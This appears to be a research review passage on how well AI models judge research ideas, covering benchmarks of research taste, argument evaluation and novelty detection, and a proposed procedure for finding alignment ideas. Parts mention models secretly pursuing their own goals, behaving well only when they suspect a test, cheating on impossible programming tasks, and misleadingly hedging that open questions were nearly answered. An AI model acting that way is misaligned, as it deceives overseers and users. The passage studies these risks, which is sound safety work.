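Baig and colleagues report that agreement between experts rose from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. The experts were confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, and on the rest they agreed no more often than chance. They were also evaluating proposals for experiments, which should be easier to judge than purely conceptual ideas.

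Some of the disagreement was avoidable, since in 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal. More often, the researchers made different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalize (23%), or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%). They also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

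For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, matched it 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The model's two figures are comparable to the 77%, but not to the 53% and 68%, which cover different pairs. With so few pairs, 60% is only narrowly better than guessing.

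Part of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. They favored proposals that answered the original question well, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. Leaving the question out raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

A larger concern is that Baig and colleagues measure agreement with a small group of researchers. A model could score well by learning the group's taste, and would then reject the same good ideas the group does. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, has a similar weakness. It tests research taste by asking models to predict how quickly papers gather citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed.

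### Judging one argument at a time

Models are better at judging single arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The largest has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on that test is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index, which adds tests of consistency and decision theory, is about 91. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6, and leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

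The main test is based on the idea that people can often agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. One position in the 2025 dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought".

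The experts considered this objection worthless, because the first premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the objection's strength at 0.9 out of 1 and called the supposed mistake "a well-known fallacy". It may have recognized a standard objection to arguments of this kind without checking whether it applied, a habit that would lead a judge to favor familiar criticisms over correct ones.

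The rising scores are encouraging, but Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person. In the 2025 version, model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, and Cooper and colleagues warned that a judge could exploit such differences in style. The task is also narrower than choosing research. The judge needs only the position and the argument against it, whereas someone choosing between two proposals has to predict what the experiments will show and how much the results will matter.

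### Whether the idea is new

Models can be much better at judging whether a question has been studied when asked directly than in their ordinary answers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. When the prompt asked in ordinary language whether anyone had studied the question, only 8% of GPT-6 Astra's answers plainly said it was open. When Zyskind asked separately for a yes or no, with the same search results, Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. The other five systems had gaps of 30 to 62 percentage points.

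A model that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on these 40 questions, since all of them were open. But the six systems were also right 89% to 99% of the time on a mix of studied and open questions, so they were not answering "no" to everything.

The ordinary answers rarely claimed that someone had already answered the question, but they usually said that related papers had nearly answered it. In a test with other questions, replacing the closest paper with a less related one reduced Astra's share of hedged answers from 70% to 18%. Across the six systems, 34 of 43 claims that a paper nearly answered one of the 40 questions were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the paper separately.

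This resembles Jeremy Howard's complaint that models mislead researchers into thinking there is nothing to explore. More capable models judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. How much harm it does is unclear. Zyskind used AI models in place of human readers. They recommended dropping a project in response to only one of 240 answers, though they often advised explaining what was new about the project.

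Zyskind's correction builds the answer from a fixed template. The template states the model's separate judgment first, then uses separate checks of the cited papers to explain what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the template raised their average from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the average only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

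The template can't correct a wrong judgment. One test used 14 studied questions for which the answering paper was missing from Astra's list and Astra didn't recall it. Astra labeled only about a fifth of them as studied, so the reliability of a "no" depends on the search behind it.

### Why a novelty grade is less useful

Asking a model to grade an idea's novelty works less well than asking it whether a question is open. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave six commercial models research ideas that conference reviewers had graded from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models often gave the same reasons as the reviewers, but they gave most ideas a middling grade, usually 3 or 4.

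Schopf and colleagues had open models reason about an idea in words, then trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' grade from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. The model then wrote a justification to fit the predicted grade. On average, this method performed 22.3% better than the best alternative, and its predictions were spread more evenly across the scale.

The starting point was very low, though. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score from 0 to 100 for each of the five grades and counts a near miss as a complete miss. The new method scored between 20.0 and 25.2, and the commercial models between 15.1 and 17.1. Choosing grades at random would score about 20 if all grades were equally common, and somewhat less otherwise. Even the improved predictions are therefore a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular idea.

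The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Zyskind reached a similar score, 24.3, by combining written ratings from several models. But the test ideas come from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may have been trained on the resulting papers. In their ordinary answers, these models classified 58% of the ideas that reviewers had graded 5 as already studied, compared with 28% of those graded 1. An idea that was highly original in 2022 may be well known by now.

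Zyskind also compared studied questions with open versions of them. Using novelty grades to tell which of two randomly chosen questions, one studied and one open, was the studied one worked 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the models' estimates of the probability that someone had studied each question worked 84% of the time.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Even if models wrote safety arguments that experts found convincing, the experts could be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains how such a mistake could end in disaster even if no model tries to deceive anyone. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. People, and later the agents, then combine the results to estimate the probability that the next generation is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

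Researchers can't directly measure whether a model would do harm if given the chance, because they would have to give a possibly dangerous model a real chance to do it. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how informative these are. If human judgment on such matters has systematic flaws, training agents to win human approval will remove only the errors that people notice.

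Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's. An agent might make a mistake that no reviewer would look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

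Errors can also recur across many results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a single assumption with a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same weights and training probably share more assumptions than a group of people does. The agents that chose nearly identical methods for reducing sycophancy are consistent with this concern, although they had all read a literature survey, which could also explain the similarity.

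Human research has most of these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They give good reasons to expect the problems to be worse with agents, but little direct evidence. People caught the failures they cite, such as false proofs and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

A commenter in *Eli's shortform feed* thinks that people greatly exaggerate the lack of feedback on alignment ideas. One person can propose a solution, another can try to break it, and both can then work out which other proposals would fail for the same reason. The commenter thinks the field's real difficulty is a lack of important concepts, much as Euclid lacked the concepts needed to begin algebraic topology. This is a good answer to the claim that conceptual ideas can't be tested, since a specific case in which a proposal fails is often easier to judge than the proposal itself. However, a proposal may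 survive only because everyone who attacked it had the same blind spot.

Another response is to train models with fewer ratings from scarce experts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. A cheap model scored the plans, and the researchers repeatedly retrained this scoring model on an expert's detailed comments. This worked as well as having the expert score every plan, and it used a tenth as many expert ratings.

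But Ye and Benton's expert was another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their experiment shows that a judge that is cheaper to run can learn to imitate a more expensive one. Since either judge could still be wrong, this doesn't address the objection by Bowkis and colleagues. Even when the expert scored every plan, training for too long led to mode collapse, and Ye and Benton had to choose a stopping point by hand.

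Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how good judges are by using problems that only experts can judge, or research completed after a model's training. Such tests need careful checks for what the model has already read. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that the post listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper released two months after the model.

### What theorists report

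People who used models for theoretical work in 2026 mostly found them better at developing an idea than at supplying one. Some of the least favorable reports come from agent foundations, a field that seeks precise mathematical accounts of concepts like agency and decision-making. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one contributor described a colleague who tries to hand work to a model at least once a day on average. Models helped most when a known fact was relevant, and they occasionally combined a few such facts to finish a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

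Someone then asked whether Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, were any different. The reply was that it was too early to tell, though both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

A more favorable example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post in LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, a feed of LessWrong posts. It uses game theory to study how people can end up in conflict with their future selves, and its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". The author had presented a simple model of self-sabotage in an earlier post, so the AI helped extend an existing line of thought.

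This fits the earlier complaint that when a researcher discussed alignment theory with Claude, it mostly summarized the researcher's own points. But these are the impressions of a few people, and we can't tell from them how often a human colleague would have come up with a useful new concept for the same problems.

### A procedure for finding new alignment ideas

Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but each step responds to a weakness researchers have found. Suppose, for example, someone wants new ways to tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

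1. Write down the known proposals before asking a model anything, and group them by how they work. One group might make tests look more like ordinary use, and another might search the model's internal state for signs that it suspects a test. Without such a list, it is easy to mistake a known idea for a new one. Leave the list out of the first requests, since a model may just repeat what the prompt contains.

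2. Ask several models from several starting points. Three models, five starting points and 20 ideas per request give 300 ideas. The starting points can be vague, such as how auditors catch fraud or how biologists observe animals without disturbing them. Then show the models the list and ask for ideas that belong to none of its groups. Merge ideas that work the same way, however differently the models word them. An idea that every model suggests is probably a default answer, but a rare one isn't necessarily good.

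3. Search for earlier work on each remaining idea. Describe how it works in plain words and in the vocabulary of other fields, because a search for the model's own terms can easily miss an older version. Have a model check the full text of each close paper separately and list the parts of the idea that the paper doesn't cover. In Zyskind's tests on the 40 conference questions, corrected answers based on full texts plainly said that the question was open 92% of the time for Astra, compared with 62% for answers based on abstracts.

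4. In a new conversation, supply the papers and ask whether anyone has studied the question. Ask for a yes or no and a probability. Avoid asking "Is this research question novel?", which produced the largest gap between answers and judgments of the wordings Zyskind tried. Treat a "no" as provisional, especially if the search was short.

5. Look for a cheap test, and decide beforehand what result would rule the idea out. Some conceptual ideas make a prediction about a small model or a simple mathematical example. For the others, ask a model from a different developer to construct a case in which the idea fails, and have a person check the case. A different model may not share the first one's blind spots.

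Experts should score the remaining ideas separately and state their confidence before discussing them. They should have more than six minutes for each idea.

The quick test doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth running. Suppose it keeps 90% of the good ideas in the example of 100 and rejects 80% of the bad ones, leaving an average of 4.5 good ideas and 19 bad ones. If the test and the judge make independent mistakes, the judge who is right 60% of the time then accepts about ten ideas, and 26% of them are good, compared with 7% without the test.
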